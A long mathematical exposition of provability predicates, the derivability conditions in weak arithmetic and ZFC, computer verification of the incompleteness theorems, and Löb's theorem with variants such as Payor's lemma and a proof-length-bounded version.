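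The numerals used so far do not work in S¹₂. The code of the numeral of x is at least exponential in x, and S¹₂ cannot prove that such a code exists for every x, because it does not prove that 2ˣ always exists. Binary numerals are short enough to solve this problem. A million, for example, has only 20 binary digits. Berarducci and Verbrugge report that S¹₂ satisfies the derivability conditions with binary numerals and an efficient coding of sequences.

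S¹₂ is not known to prove the general principle. When y is a million, a statement about all i < y covers a million cases, and the proof we constructed above has a separate part for each one, which makes it far too long for S¹₂. There may be a shorter proof, but showing that there always is one would settle a major question in complexity theory. Berarducci and Verbrugge discuss this for a close relative of S¹₂ called IΔ₀ + Ω₁, which has induction for all formulas with bounded quantifiers. If it proved σ(x) → □σ(ẋ) for every Σ1 formula σ, then NP would equal co-NP. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that we can check quickly, and co-NP is the same for "no" answers. Most researchers expect the two to differ.

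Roughly, the connection comes from the statement that no assignment of true and false satisfies the propositional formula coded by x. Verifying this directly means checking exponentially many assignments. If the theory proved that every true statement of this form has a proof, that proof could not be very long, because the theory is too weak to prove that very large numbers exist. It would therefore be a short certificate that x has no satisfying assignment. *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic* (Verbrugge and Visser, 1994) shows that if NP and co-NP differ, bounded arithmetic does not prove that every true statement of a given form has a proof, even in the very special case of statements that a proof of one sentence comes before any proof of another.

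All of this concerns formulas with free variables. For sentences, Berarducci and Verbrugge could not rule out the principle even assuming that NP and co-NP differ, and Saitou and Noguchi still list the question for S¹₂ as open in 2026. A positive answer would have the surprising consequence that every problem in both NP and co-NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

D3 can be proved without settling this question. With efficient coding, a Σ₁ᵇ formula can express "p is a proof of x", because a computer can check a proof in time polynomial in its length. So it is enough to prove σ → □σ for Σ₁ᵇ formulas σ, which the weak theories can do.

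Another option is to change the definition of Σ1. Solovay (2007), in *Sigma-1 Completeness*, proposed sentences of the form "there is a y such that this Turing machine halts on x and y in fewer steps than the length of its input". PA proves that every ordinary Σ1 sentence is equivalent to one of these, though a weak theory may not. Solovay considered provable Σ1-completeness in S¹₂ routine for these sentences. He found it hard to see how to prove anything with less induction, and called S¹₂ "bedrock". This is consistent with the question being open, because his sentences leave out the long searches through bounded quantifiers that cause the difficulty.

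### Checking the proof by computer

Textbooks usually work out a few cases of this induction and leave the rest to the reader, but a proof assistant requires all of them. Natarajan Shankar carried out the first computer verification of an incompleteness theorem in 1986, but the second theorem was much harder to verify in full. In their survey of earlier work, Saitou and Noguchi point out that Russell O'Connor's version took several of the facts needed for the second theorem as axioms, and that Lawrence Paulson's used finite sets instead of arithmetic. Other versions assumed the derivability conditions without constructing a predicate that satisfies them.

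In their own verification, described in a September 2026 report, Saitou and Noguchi assume none of this and work entirely within arithmetic. They finished verifying both incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem on provability logic the following April, without any AI-generated code. Their first incompleteness theorem needs very little arithmetic. The theory must be Σ1-sound and prove facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. For the second, the theory must include IΣ1.

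Saitou and Noguchi proved D3 by reasoning about structures, as they did for D2. The obvious alternative was to write out the formal derivation of σ → □σ in IΣ1 for a Σ1 sentence σ, but they considered it hardly practical. It would have involved three formal systems: Lean, IΣ1 defined inside Lean, and the system of coded proofs that □ refers to. The main step of their proof is to show that if σ is true in an arbitrary structure V satisfying IΣ1, then V contains an element that satisfies the definition of a proof of σ. It follows that IΣ1 proves σ → □σ, and applying this to the sentence □φ gives D3.

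The one remaining restriction is that induction in V is valid only for properties definable by a sufficiently simple formula, because V may contain elements larger than every ordinary number. Saitou and Noguchi therefore had to track the complexity of every definition, and they automated most of this work. They also chose a coding that suits recursive definitions, in which a number codes the set of positions of the 1s in its binary expansion. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so it codes the set {0, 1, 3}. They used this coding to build a general method for defining objects in stages. The method gives terms, formulas and proofs each a definition of the right complexity and their own induction principle.

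The Lean code also separates T's two roles. The outer theory is IΣ1. For D3, the theory inside the box only has to include PA⁻, a finite list of basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, without induction.

The argument through structures relies on the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a derivation of D3 exists but does not produce one. Saitou and Noguchi think writing out the derivation would still be worthwhile, because the operations on formulas and proofs that it requires are constructive and can be developed in theories as weak as S¹₂.

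## Checking the conditions for ZFC

The standard provability predicate of ZFC satisfies D1, D2 and D3. We don't have to assume that ZFC is consistent, because each condition only requires building new proofs from given ones. (If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including every instance of the conditions.)

The arguments so far concerned theories about numbers, but ZFC is about sets. To adapt them to ZFC, we can either define the natural numbers as sets or code formulas directly as finite sets.

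### Interpreting PA in ZFC

ZFC proves that there is a smallest set ω that contains 0 (the empty set) and contains x ∪ {x} whenever it contains x. The members of ω serve as the natural numbers. Each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 1 is {0} and 2 is {0, 1}. To translate a sentence of PA, we restrict its quantifiers to ω and replace + and × with their set-theoretic definitions.

ZFC proves the translation of every axiom of PA. The only interesting case is induction. Suppose that B holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. By separation, one of ZFC's axiom schemas, the members of ω with property B form a set. This set contains 0 and contains x ∪ {x} whenever it contains x, so it is all of ω, because ω is the smallest such set. The proof of each induction axiom thus uses one instance of separation. ZFC therefore proves the translation of every theorem of PA.

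Now let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a ZFC proof of φ". D1 holds because if ZFC proves φ, then PA proves □φ by computation, and so ZFC proves □φ too. The earlier argument in PA for D2 carries over, since it didn't depend on which axioms the proofs used.

D3 needs one more step. Saitou and Noguchi define D1 and D2 even when the theories inside and outside the box have different languages, but they define D3 only for a single language, because it puts □φ itself inside the box. For ZFC, the sentence inside the box has to be the translation of □φ. We already know that PA proves "if □φ is true, then Robinson arithmetic Q proves □φ". Q has finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves the translation of each one. PA therefore proves that if Q proves □φ, then ZFC proves its translation. This gives □φ → □□φ in PA, and hence in ZFC.

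The language of ZFC has no symbols apart from ∈ and the logical ones, so it has no numerals, and ⌜φ⌝ can't be a term. Instead, we describe each code with a formula. "x is 0" means that x has no members, "x is 1" means that 0 is its only member, and so on. Then □φ means that some x fits the description of the code of φ and satisfies Pr(x). ZFC proves that exactly one set fits each description, so the arguments work unchanged.

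ZFC also has infinitely many axioms. A common version has seven single axioms (extensionality, pairing, union, power set, infinity, foundation and choice) and two schemas, separation and replacement. We just used separation. Replacement guarantees that if a formula assigns exactly one y to each member of a set, then these y form a set. We can recognise instances of either schema by the same bounded search as for PA's induction axioms, so Pr is still Σ1.

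### Coding formulas as finite sets

A set is hereditarily finite if it is finite and all its members are hereditarily finite. Every number in ω is hereditarily finite, and so is {{0}, 5}. In ZFC, the hereditarily finite sets form a set called V_ω. Formulas and proofs are finite objects, so each can be represented by a set in V_ω.

Stanisław Świerczkowski worked out the incompleteness theorems in the theory HF, which is only about hereditarily finite sets. Its language has ∈, the constant 0 and an operation ◁, where x ◁ y is x with y added as a member. One axiom defines 0 as the set with no members, and another defines ◁. The third is an induction schema: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x ◁ y whenever it holds of x and of y, then it holds of every set.

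We code formulas directly as sets. Each variable xₙ has the code n, and the symbol ∈ has the code ⟨0, 0⟩. The formula x₁ ∈ x₂ is the triple ⟨⟨0, 0⟩, 1, 2⟩. We build triples from pairs, and the pair ⟨x, y⟩ is the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The proof that this set determines x and y takes a few lines, whereas the proof for 2ˣ × 3ʸ requires unique factorisation.

*A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson 2014) used this approach for the first computer verification of the second theorem, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Paulson doubts that the set-theoretic pair is any more natural than 2ˣ × 3ʸ, but agrees that it saves work. Inside HF, he needed a few laws of addition and some facts about finite sequences, but no multiplication. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson 2021) reports that the proofs of both theorems take under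 12,400 lines. Formal derivations inside HF are still tedious, and the elementary properties of "subset" alone took more than 200 lines.

Sets make one step harder. The proof of D3 uses the numeral of x, and each number has only one numeral. A set can have several names. For example, {0, 1} is both (0 ◁ 0) ◁ 1 and (0 ◁ 1) ◁ 0. Świerczkowski's solution was to put all hereditarily finite sets in order and use the order to pick one name for each set. Paulson found a significant gap in this part of the proof, and thought that developing the ordering inside HF would take considerable effort. He proved instead that the choice of name doesn't matter. If x ∈ y, then HF proves the corresponding sentence for any names of x and y, and the same holds for x ⊆ y. He proved the two claims together by induction, using equivalences such as

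x₁ ◁ x₂ ⊆ y if and only if x₁ ⊆ y and x₂ ∈ y,

which reduce each case to shorter names. This part took under 450 lines.

Paulson's theorems also allow one extra axiom, which can be any true sentence about hereditarily finite sets. A later Isabelle development requires only that the extended theory be consistent. Bailitis has since added Löb's theorem for HF.

None of these theorems applies directly to ZFC, because ZFC is not an extension of HF. The property "x is finite" holds of 0, and adding one member to a finite set leaves it finite, so HF proves by induction that every set is finite. This contradicts ZFC's axiom of infinity. As Paulson notes, HF is equivalent to ZF with the axiom of infinity negated. But ZFC interprets HF, because HF's axioms become theorems of ZFC when we restrict all quantifiers to V_ω. To get the predicate for ZFC, we must also replace "x is an axiom of HF" with "x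 is an axiom of ZFC" in the definition of a proof.

ZFC proves that the number-based and set-based predicates are equivalent. One way to match numbers with sets is the binary coding that Saitou and Noguchi used inside arithmetic, where 11 coded the set of numbers {0, 1, 3}. If we treat these members as codes too, they stand for 0, {0} and {0, {0}}, which are the sets 0, 1 and 2, so 11 codes the set {0, 1, 2}, or 3.

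Saitou and Noguchi's theorems cover only theories in the language of arithmetic. They plan to verify the interpretation of PA in ZF, which would let them extend the incompleteness theorems to set theory without repeating the proofs. They knew of no earlier computer verification of interpretability in general.

### Two kinds of Σ1 sentence

Set theorists also classify formulas as Σ1, and confusing their definition with the arithmetical one leads to false conclusions about provability. In the Lévy hierarchy, a formula is Δ0 if all its quantifiers have the form "for all x in a" or "for some x in a", and Σ1 if it consists of "there is a set x such that" followed by a Δ0 formula. The arithmetical definition has the same form, with < in place of ∈, but in set theory a can be infinite. *Forcing as a computational process* (2020) points out that "for all x in a" may then stand for infinitely many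 independent statements.

The proof of provable Σ1-completeness fails here. We handled "for all i < y" by combining y separate proofs into one, but a finite proof cannot combine separate proofs for each member of an infinite set a.

The Gödel sentence G of ZFC is a simple counterexample. It is equivalent to "no number p codes a proof of G", which is not an arithmetical Σ1 sentence. In set theory, we can write it as "there are sets w, a and m such that w is ω, a and m are its addition and multiplication tables, and no p in w codes a proof of G". The remaining quantifiers are bounded, so this is a Lévy Σ1 sentence. Every arithmetical sentence can be written as a Lévy Σ1 sentence in the same way. But if ZFC is Σ1-sound, it doesn't prove G → □G, for the same reason as PA.

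For a more set-theoretic example, let σ be "there is a transitive model of ZFC". A set M is transitive if every member of a member of M is a member of M. It is a model of ZFC if all the axioms are true when the quantifiers range over M. We can express σ as "there are a transitive set M and a table s of which formulas hold in M, and every axiom of ZFC is marked true in s". If we add a few auxiliary sets as further witnesses, we can bound all the other quantifiers, so σ is Lévy Σ1.

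If ZFC proved σ → □σ, it would also prove ¬σ. To see this, we argue in ZFC and assume σ.

1. Choose a transitive model M of ZFC that appears as early as possible in the hierarchy of sets. No member of M is a transitive model of ZFC, because members appear earlier.
2. From σ → □σ we get □σ, so σ has a proof in ZFC. All the axioms hold in M and the rules of logic preserve truth in M, so σ holds in M.
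3. So M has a member N that satisfies the definition of a transitive model of ZFC when the quantifiers range over M. Since M is transitive, it contains all the members of N and all their members, so N really is transitive. The table for N is also correct, because M has the same natural numbers and formulas as the whole universe, and the rules for filling in the table refer only to N and the table itself.
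4. So N is a transitive model of ZFC and a member of M, which contradicts the choice of M.

Most set theorists don't expect ZFC to refute σ. If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, for instance, then V_κ is a transitive model of ZFC. If ZFC + σ is consistent, then ZFC does not prove σ → □σ.

D3 is unaffected, because □φ is Σ1 in the arithmetical sense: its witness is a finite proof.

### Which theories ZFC proves sound

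By Löb's theorem, ZFC proves □φ → φ only when φ is a theorem of ZFC. ZFC can prove much more about weaker theories.

Since ω is a set, ZFC can define a table of the arithmetical formulas that hold in ω for each assignment of values to their variables. It can then prove that every axiom of PA is true in ω and that the rules of inference preserve truth. So ZFC proves the single sentence "every theorem of PA is true", and therefore that PA is consistent. This works even though PA has infinitely many axioms, because one set, ω, satisfies them all.

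The same method works for part of ZFC itself. Let V_0 be the empty set, let V_(α+1) be the set of all subsets of V_α, and take unions at limit stages. The set V_(ω+ω) satisfies every axiom of ZFC except some instances of replacement. Replacement fails for the function that sends each natural number n to ω + n, because every ω + n is in V_(ω+ω) but the set of all of them is not. So ZFC proves in a single theorem that its axioms other than replacement are consistent.

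With replacement included, ZFC can handle any finite number of axioms. The tool is the reflection theorem, by which, for any finite list of formulas, some V_α agrees with the whole universe about all of them. The difficult case is a formula such as "there is a y with ψ(x, y)", because the only suitable y might lie outside V_α. We fix this in stages:

1. Start with any V_α₀.
2. For each x in V_α₀ that has a suitable y, find the first level at which one appears. By replacement, these levels form a set, so some V_α₁ contains a suitable y for each of these x.
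3. Repeat this to obtain V_α₂, V_α₃ and so on, and let V_α be the union.

Every x in V_α belongs to some V_αₙ, so if x has a suitable y at all, it has one in V_α. The same argument works for any finite list of formulas at once. *What David Teaches Goliath* (2026) gives the stronger result that, for each n, ZFC proves there are arbitrarily high levels V_α that agree with the universe on all Lévy Σₙ formulas.

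Let F be a finite set of ZFC axioms, and write □_F for provability from F. ZFC proves □_F φ → φ for every sentence φ. Some V_α agrees with the universe about φ and the axioms in F. The axioms in F are true, so they hold in V_α. If F proves φ, then φ also holds in V_α, so φ is true. Taking φ to be ⊥ shows that F is consistent. A theory is *reflexive* if it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) gives PA as another example. *The Sigma_1-definable universal finite sequence* (2019) notes that all extensions of ZF have a similar property, so adding axioms to ZFC doesn't destroy it.

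If ZFC is consistent, no finite list of axioms could replace its schemas. If a finite list F implied all of ZFC, F would prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of □_F φ → φ is different for each F and φ, because the construction of V_α uses the formulas themselves. A single proof for all formulas would need a formula that defines truth for the whole language of set theory, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *What David Teaches Goliath* recalls that ZFC can define truth for Σₙ formulas for each particular n, but these definitions don't combine into a single definition for all formulas.

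If ZFC is consistent, it also can't prove the single sentence "every finite part of ZFC is consistent". A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so this sentence is equivalent to Con(ZFC). Yet ZFC proves "for every finite part F, ZFC proves that F is consistent". *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) describes the reflection theorem as an algorithm that takes a formula and outputs a ZFC proof, and adds that PA can prove this form of the theorem. ZFC can't get from "ZFC proves that F is consistent" to "F is consistent" when F is unspecified.

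Grobner uses this algorithm to check proofs one at a time. Given any supposed proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, his procedure lists the axioms that occur in it, generates a proof in ZF that these axioms are consistent, and on that basis rejects the supposed proof as invalid. He regards this as a meaningful way to verify ZF's consistency within ZF, though he agrees that it yields neither Con(ZF) nor the general implication □φ → φ.

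### What each conclusion assumes

In the table, G is the Gödel sentence of ZFC and σ is the sentence "there is a transitive model of ZFC". Σ1-soundness means soundness for arithmetical Σ1 sentences.

| Conclusion | Assumption that suffices |
|---|---|
| □ satisfies D1, D2 and D3 | none |
| ZFC proves τ → □τ for every arithmetical Σ1 sentence τ | none |
| ZFC proves that PA is sound | none |
| ZFC proves □_F φ → φ for each finite part F and each φ | none |
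| ZFC proves neither G nor Con(ZFC) | ZFC is consistent |
| ZFC proves neither ¬G nor ¬Con(ZFC) | ZFC is Σ1-sound |
| If ZFC proves □φ, it proves φ | ZFC is Σ1-sound |
| ZFC does not prove σ → □σ | ZFC + σ is consistent |

As with PA, adding ¬Con(ZFC) to ZFC gives a theory that is consistent if ZFC is, but not Σ1-sound. Bresolin and Mamino note in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) that Lean can construct a model of this theory. The supposed proof of ⊥ in such a model is again an extra element beyond the ordinary numbers. A transitive model of ZFC has no such elements, because its ω is the real one. So if a transitive model exists, every arithmetical sentence that ZFC proves is true, and in particular ZFC is Σ1-sound.

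## Deriving Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem

We have already used Löb's theorem to identify the sentences φ for which PA or ZFC proves □φ → φ. The theorem's proof needs only a reasonable provability predicate and the diagonal lemma.

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

### The derivation

The proof imitates a paradox about truth, which Löb describes at the end of his paper. Let B be the sentence "If B is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose B is true. Then both the implication and its first half hold, so the moon is made of cheese. We have shown that if B is true, the moon is made of cheese. This is B itself, so B is true, and therefore the moon is made of cheese.

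T can't reproduce the paradox, because by Tarski's theorem no formula defines truth for T's whole language. But T does have a formula for provability, Pr(x). Applying the diagonal lemma to Pr(x) → φ gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. The derivation is as follows.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1 applied to line 2 |
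| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2 and line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis of the theorem |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | lines 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | D1 applied to line 11 |
| 13 | φ | lines 10 and 12 |

The first eight lines hold for every φ. They correspond to the first half of the paradox, but they show only that if ψ is provable, then φ is *provable*. We need line 9 to conclude φ itself. If φ is "2 + 2 = 5", PA proves the first eight lines but not line 9 (if PA is consistent), so the argument stops at line 8.

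Saitou and Noguchi verified Löb's theorem in Lean for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, without using the predicate's definition. The theorem holds trivially even for the predicate x = x. T then proves □φ for every φ, so if it also proves □φ → φ, it proves φ by modus ponens.

### Henkin's question

Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or independent. Let η be such a sentence, so that T ⊢ η ↔ □η. Then T ⊢ □η → η, so η is provable in T by Löb's theorem.

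This was hard to guess from the equivalence alone, which allows η and □η to be both true or both false. The sentence "this sentence is true" has the same difficulty. Halbach and Visser report that whether one arithmetical version of it is provable, refutable or independent depends on the coding and on how we construct the sentence. Löb's answer doesn't depend on these choices. It covers every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, including trivial ones such as 0 = 0.

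For the standard predicate, it was already clear in 1952 that a consistent T could not refute η. If T refuted η, it would prove ¬□η. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so ¬□η implies Con(T), and T would prove its own consistency. Halbach and Visser think Henkin probably noticed this, which would explain why he asked only whether the sentence was provable or independent.

Henkin suggested a simpler version of Kreisel's predicate with a refutable Henkin sentence. It uses a term t that names the sentence "t ≠ t and Pr(t)", and defines Pr′(x) as "x ≠ t and Pr(x)". Then Pr′(t) is the sentence that t names, so it is a Henkin sentence for Pr′, and PA refutes it because t ≠ t is false. Pr′ still holds of exactly the theorems of PA, since it excludes only this sentence, which PA refutes.

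Löb's theorem doesn't apply to Pr′ because D2 fails. PA proves ⊥ → σ, where σ is the refutable sentence, so it proves Pr′(⌜⊥ → σ⌝). If D2 held, PA would also prove Pr′(⌜⊥⌝) → Pr′(⌜σ⌝). PA refutes Pr′(⌜σ⌝), so it would then refute Pr′(⌜⊥⌝). Since PA proves that Pr′(⌜⊥⌝) is equivalent to □⊥, it would prove its own consistency.

Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The referee pointed out that the method proved the general theorem and suggested including the paradox. When Visser later asked Henkin, he confirmed that he had been the referee.

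### The theorem inside T

T also proves a formalised version of Löb's theorem:

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Let λ be the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. We could prove λ by repeating the derivation of Löb's theorem inside the box, but Halbach and Visser give a shorter argument that applies Löb's theorem to λ itself. It is then enough to show T ⊢ □λ → λ. Working in T, we assume □λ and □(□φ → φ) and derive □φ.

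1. D3 and the assumption □(□φ → φ) give □□(□φ → φ).
2. The assumption □λ is □(□(□φ → φ) → □φ). Combining it with step 1 by D2 gives □□φ.
3. Combining □(□φ → φ) with □□φ by D2 gives □φ.

So T ⊢ □λ → λ, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ λ.

Löb's theorem follows from its formalised version. If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) by D1, so T ⊢ □φ by the formalised version, and hence T ⊢ φ by the hypothesis.

Dick de Jongh found that the formalised theorem also implies D3. Let χ be φ ∧ □φ. Since χ implies φ, T proves □χ → □φ, and therefore φ → (□χ → χ). Putting a box on both sides gives □φ → □(□χ → χ), and the formalised theorem turns this into □φ → □χ. But χ also implies □φ, so □χ implies □□φ, and D3 follows. Given D1, D2 and the diagonal lemma, D3 and the formalised theorem are therefore equivalent. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) derives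 the original theorem from a weakened form of D3 that does not in general yield the formalised version.

### The second incompleteness theorem

When φ is ⊥, the implication □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), and the conclusion of Löb's theorem becomes T ⊢ ⊥. So if T proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent. Equivalently, a consistent theory with a reasonable provability predicate does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

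The formalised version of Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥ is □Con(T) → □⊥, or equivalently Con(T) → ¬□Con(T). T therefore proves that if T is consistent, T doesn't prove Con(T).

We can also prove the second incompleteness theorem without using Löb's theorem. In September 2012, Richard Heck posted a direct proof from D1, D2 and D3 to the foundations of mathematics mailing list, wrote that it involved none of the reasoning behind Löb's theorem, and asked whether anyone knew a source for it. Sambin (2012), in *The Derivability Conditions*, replied that the proof looked like folklore, though he couldn't remember seeing it in print, and he wanted to hear more before agreeing that it avoided the reasoning behind Löb's theorem. George Boolos's textbook derives the second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem, and Rautenberg's uses the uniqueness of certain self-referential sentences.

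Visser then noticed that the proof generalises to a proof of Löb's theorem. Heck (2012), in *The Derivability Conditions, Again*, worked out the details. The two proofs share the first eight lines of the table and differ only in how they end. When φ is ⊥, line 1 is ψ ↔ (□ψ → ⊥), so T proves ψ equivalent to ¬□ψ. In other words, ψ is the Gödel sentence G, and line 8 is □G → □⊥. The direct proof continues from there:

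1. Reversing line 8 gives Con(T) → ¬□G.
2. T proves that ¬□G is equivalent to G, so T ⊢ Con(T) → G.
3. Suppose T proves Con(T). Then it proves G, and by D1 it proves □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so T is inconsistent.

T also proves the converse of step 2. Since T ⊢ ⊥ → G, it proves □⊥ → □G, and therefore ¬□G → Con(T). Because T proves G → ¬□G, it also proves G → Con(T). Every Gödel sentence for the same predicate is therefore provably equivalent to Con(T) in T.

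When teaching, Heck preferred to give the direct proof first and then generalise it to Löb's theorem. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) also presents Löb's theorem as a straightforward extension, but points out that we could prove it first and derive the second incompleteness theorem as a corollary.

We can derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem by applying it to a different theory. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom ¬φ. Then T′ proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent, and T′ can prove this equivalence, so T′ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

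### Why T cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ

The claim that if φ has a proof, then φ is true is a substantial one when φ is false. For example, PA proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, so in PA the sentence □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5 is equivalent to ¬□(2 + 2 = 5). This means that 2 + 2 = 5 has no PA proof of any length, which is another way to state that PA is consistent.

Suppose T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, just because proofs are reliable. Then, by Löb's theorem, T would prove any open conjecture and also its negation, so T would be inconsistent.

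If we already have a proof of φ in T, we don't need □φ → φ to accept φ. The implication is useful only when we have □φ in T but no proof of φ. In that case, □φ means only that some p satisfies Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝). As we saw with PA + ¬Con(PA), p need not be an ordinary number, so it may not give us an actual proof of φ.

ZFC proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every arithmetical sentence φ, so Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt these implications. The theorem limits only what a theory can prove about its own proofs, which is why it matters for attempts to model a reasoner that trusts itself.

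In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell compare the hypothesis □φ → φ to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because φ would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that φ is self-fulfilling in this sense, then T proves φ. They describe the second incompleteness theorem as the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

### Payor's lemma

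The sentence ψ is the least intuitive part of the proof, because it has no obvious connection to φ. Critch and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether a *proof* that refers to itself could replace ψ. It would start with "this proof is a proof of φ", conclude □φ, and then use □φ → φ to conclude φ.

James Payor's lemma, which Andrew Critch published in early 2023, also avoids ψ, but by starting from a different hypothesis.

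**Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Here x is a sentence. The proof takes six lines:

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), by propositional logic.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by hypothesis.
4. T ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1 applied to line 4.
6. T ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* also points out that D3 is unnecessary.

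Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so with D3 we could finish by applying that theorem. We don't need D3 here because we have proved □x → x, and Payor's hypothesis gives x from the provability of □x → x. For a reasonable predicate, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because line 2 gives one direction of □x ↔ □(□x → x) and the formalised Löb theorem gives the other. Without D3, Payor's hypothesis can be stronger than Löb's.

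The case x = ⊥ makes the difference clearer. □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(T), so Payor's hypothesis becomes ¬□Con(T). The lemma therefore implies that a consistent T cannot prove "T does not prove Con(T)". The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T cannot prove Con(T) itself. This does not follow from D1 and D2 alone, because Feferman's unusual predicate satisfies both and PA proves the consistency statement built from it.

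The lemma is useful when we can choose x so that the hypothesis holds by design. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* takes x to be "the group cooperates" and reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy". The hypothesis then means that the group cooperates if it is verifiably trustworthy, and the conclusion is that it cooperates. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* adds that the lemma may extend to reasoners who assign probabilities, for whom Löb's theorem fails.

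### Limiting the length of proofs

So far, □ has covered proofs of any length, but a computer program can search only up to some limit. The bounded version, □_k φ, means that some proof of φ in T has at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, T *does* prove □_k φ → φ. Only finitely many strings have at most k symbols, so T can prove the result of checking them all. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ. If none is, then T proves ¬□_k φ. The implication follows in either case.

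This seems to avoid Löb's theorem, but only by giving a separate and very long proof for each k. To rely on the implication in general, we would want one proof that covers every k, and Löb's theorem applies to that general statement. If φ doesn't mention k, then "for all k, □_k φ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ, because every proof has some finite length. So T proves the general statement only if it proves φ.

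Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for sentences that depend on k, such as "this program, when it searches for proofs of up to k symbols, finds one and cooperates". Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f(k) be the length limit.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose f is an increasing computable function that grows fast enough, and T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k above some k₁. Then there is a k₂ such that T proves p(k) for all k above k₂.

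The proof follows the table for Löb's theorem, but we must track the length of every proof inside a box. An earlier version of the paper, Critch (2016), gives the following proof lengths. The constants c, C and E depend on the proof system, and lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits of k.

| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| D1 | If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then T ⊢ □_k φ |
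| D2 | T ⊢ □_a (φ→ψ) → (□_b φ → □_(a+b+c) ψ) |
| Inserting a number | T ⊢ □_N (for all k, φ(k)) → for all k, □_(C+2N+lg k) φ(k) |
| D3 | T ⊢ □_k φ → □_(Ek) □_k φ |

In D2, we write the two proofs one after the other and add a last line, as before. With abbreviations, that line adds only a constant length. The third condition, which is new, gives the increase in length when we apply a general proof to a particular k. Most of the increase comes from writing out formulas again and inserting the name of k. In D3, the factor E is the proof length needed to verify, inside T, a proof of k symbols.

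Take f(k) = k, and let g be the square root of k, rounded down. The argument has six steps:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that T proves equivalent to □_g ψ(k) → p(k).
2. We argue in T and suppose □_g ψ(k). Then □_g ψ(k) → p(k) has a proof of about g symbols, plus a few multiples of lg k.
3. By D3, □_g ψ(k) has a proof of at most Eg symbols.
4. Joining these proofs gives a proof of p(k) with about g + Eg symbols. When k is large this is less than k, so □_k p(k) holds, and the hypothesis gives p(k). We have shown that □_g ψ(k) implies p(k), and therefore ψ(k) holds for all large k.
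5. The argument up to this point is a single proof of some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular k takes C + 2N + lg k symbols, which is less than g when k is large. So T proves □_g ψ(k) for all large k.
6. By step 4, □_g ψ(k) implies p(k), so T proves p(k) for all large k.

Suppose N is 100,000, E is 1,000 and C is negligible. If k is a trillion, then g is a million and lg k is about 40. The proof in step 5 has about 200,040 symbols, well below a million, and the proof in step 4 has about a billion, well below a trillion. If k is only 10,000, then g is 100, and the proof in step 5 is far too long.

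Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the theorem, because the self-referential argument has a fixed length apart from the symbols needed to write k, and squaring k only doubles the number of digits. Any limit that grows reasonably fast will eventually leave enough room for the argument. The same reasoning applies to a single k. If T had a proof of □_k φ → φ much shorter than k, the whole argument would fit within the limit and prove φ. So when φ is not a theorem, the proofs of □_k φ → φ have to be long for large k.

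With the values in the table, the theorem holds if f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of lg k. Some growth is necessary. If f(k) were always 10, a consistent T could prove, by checking every string of up to 10 symbols, that none of them is a proof of ⊥. The hypothesis of the theorem would then hold with ⊥ as p(k), but the conclusion would fail because T does not prove ⊥.

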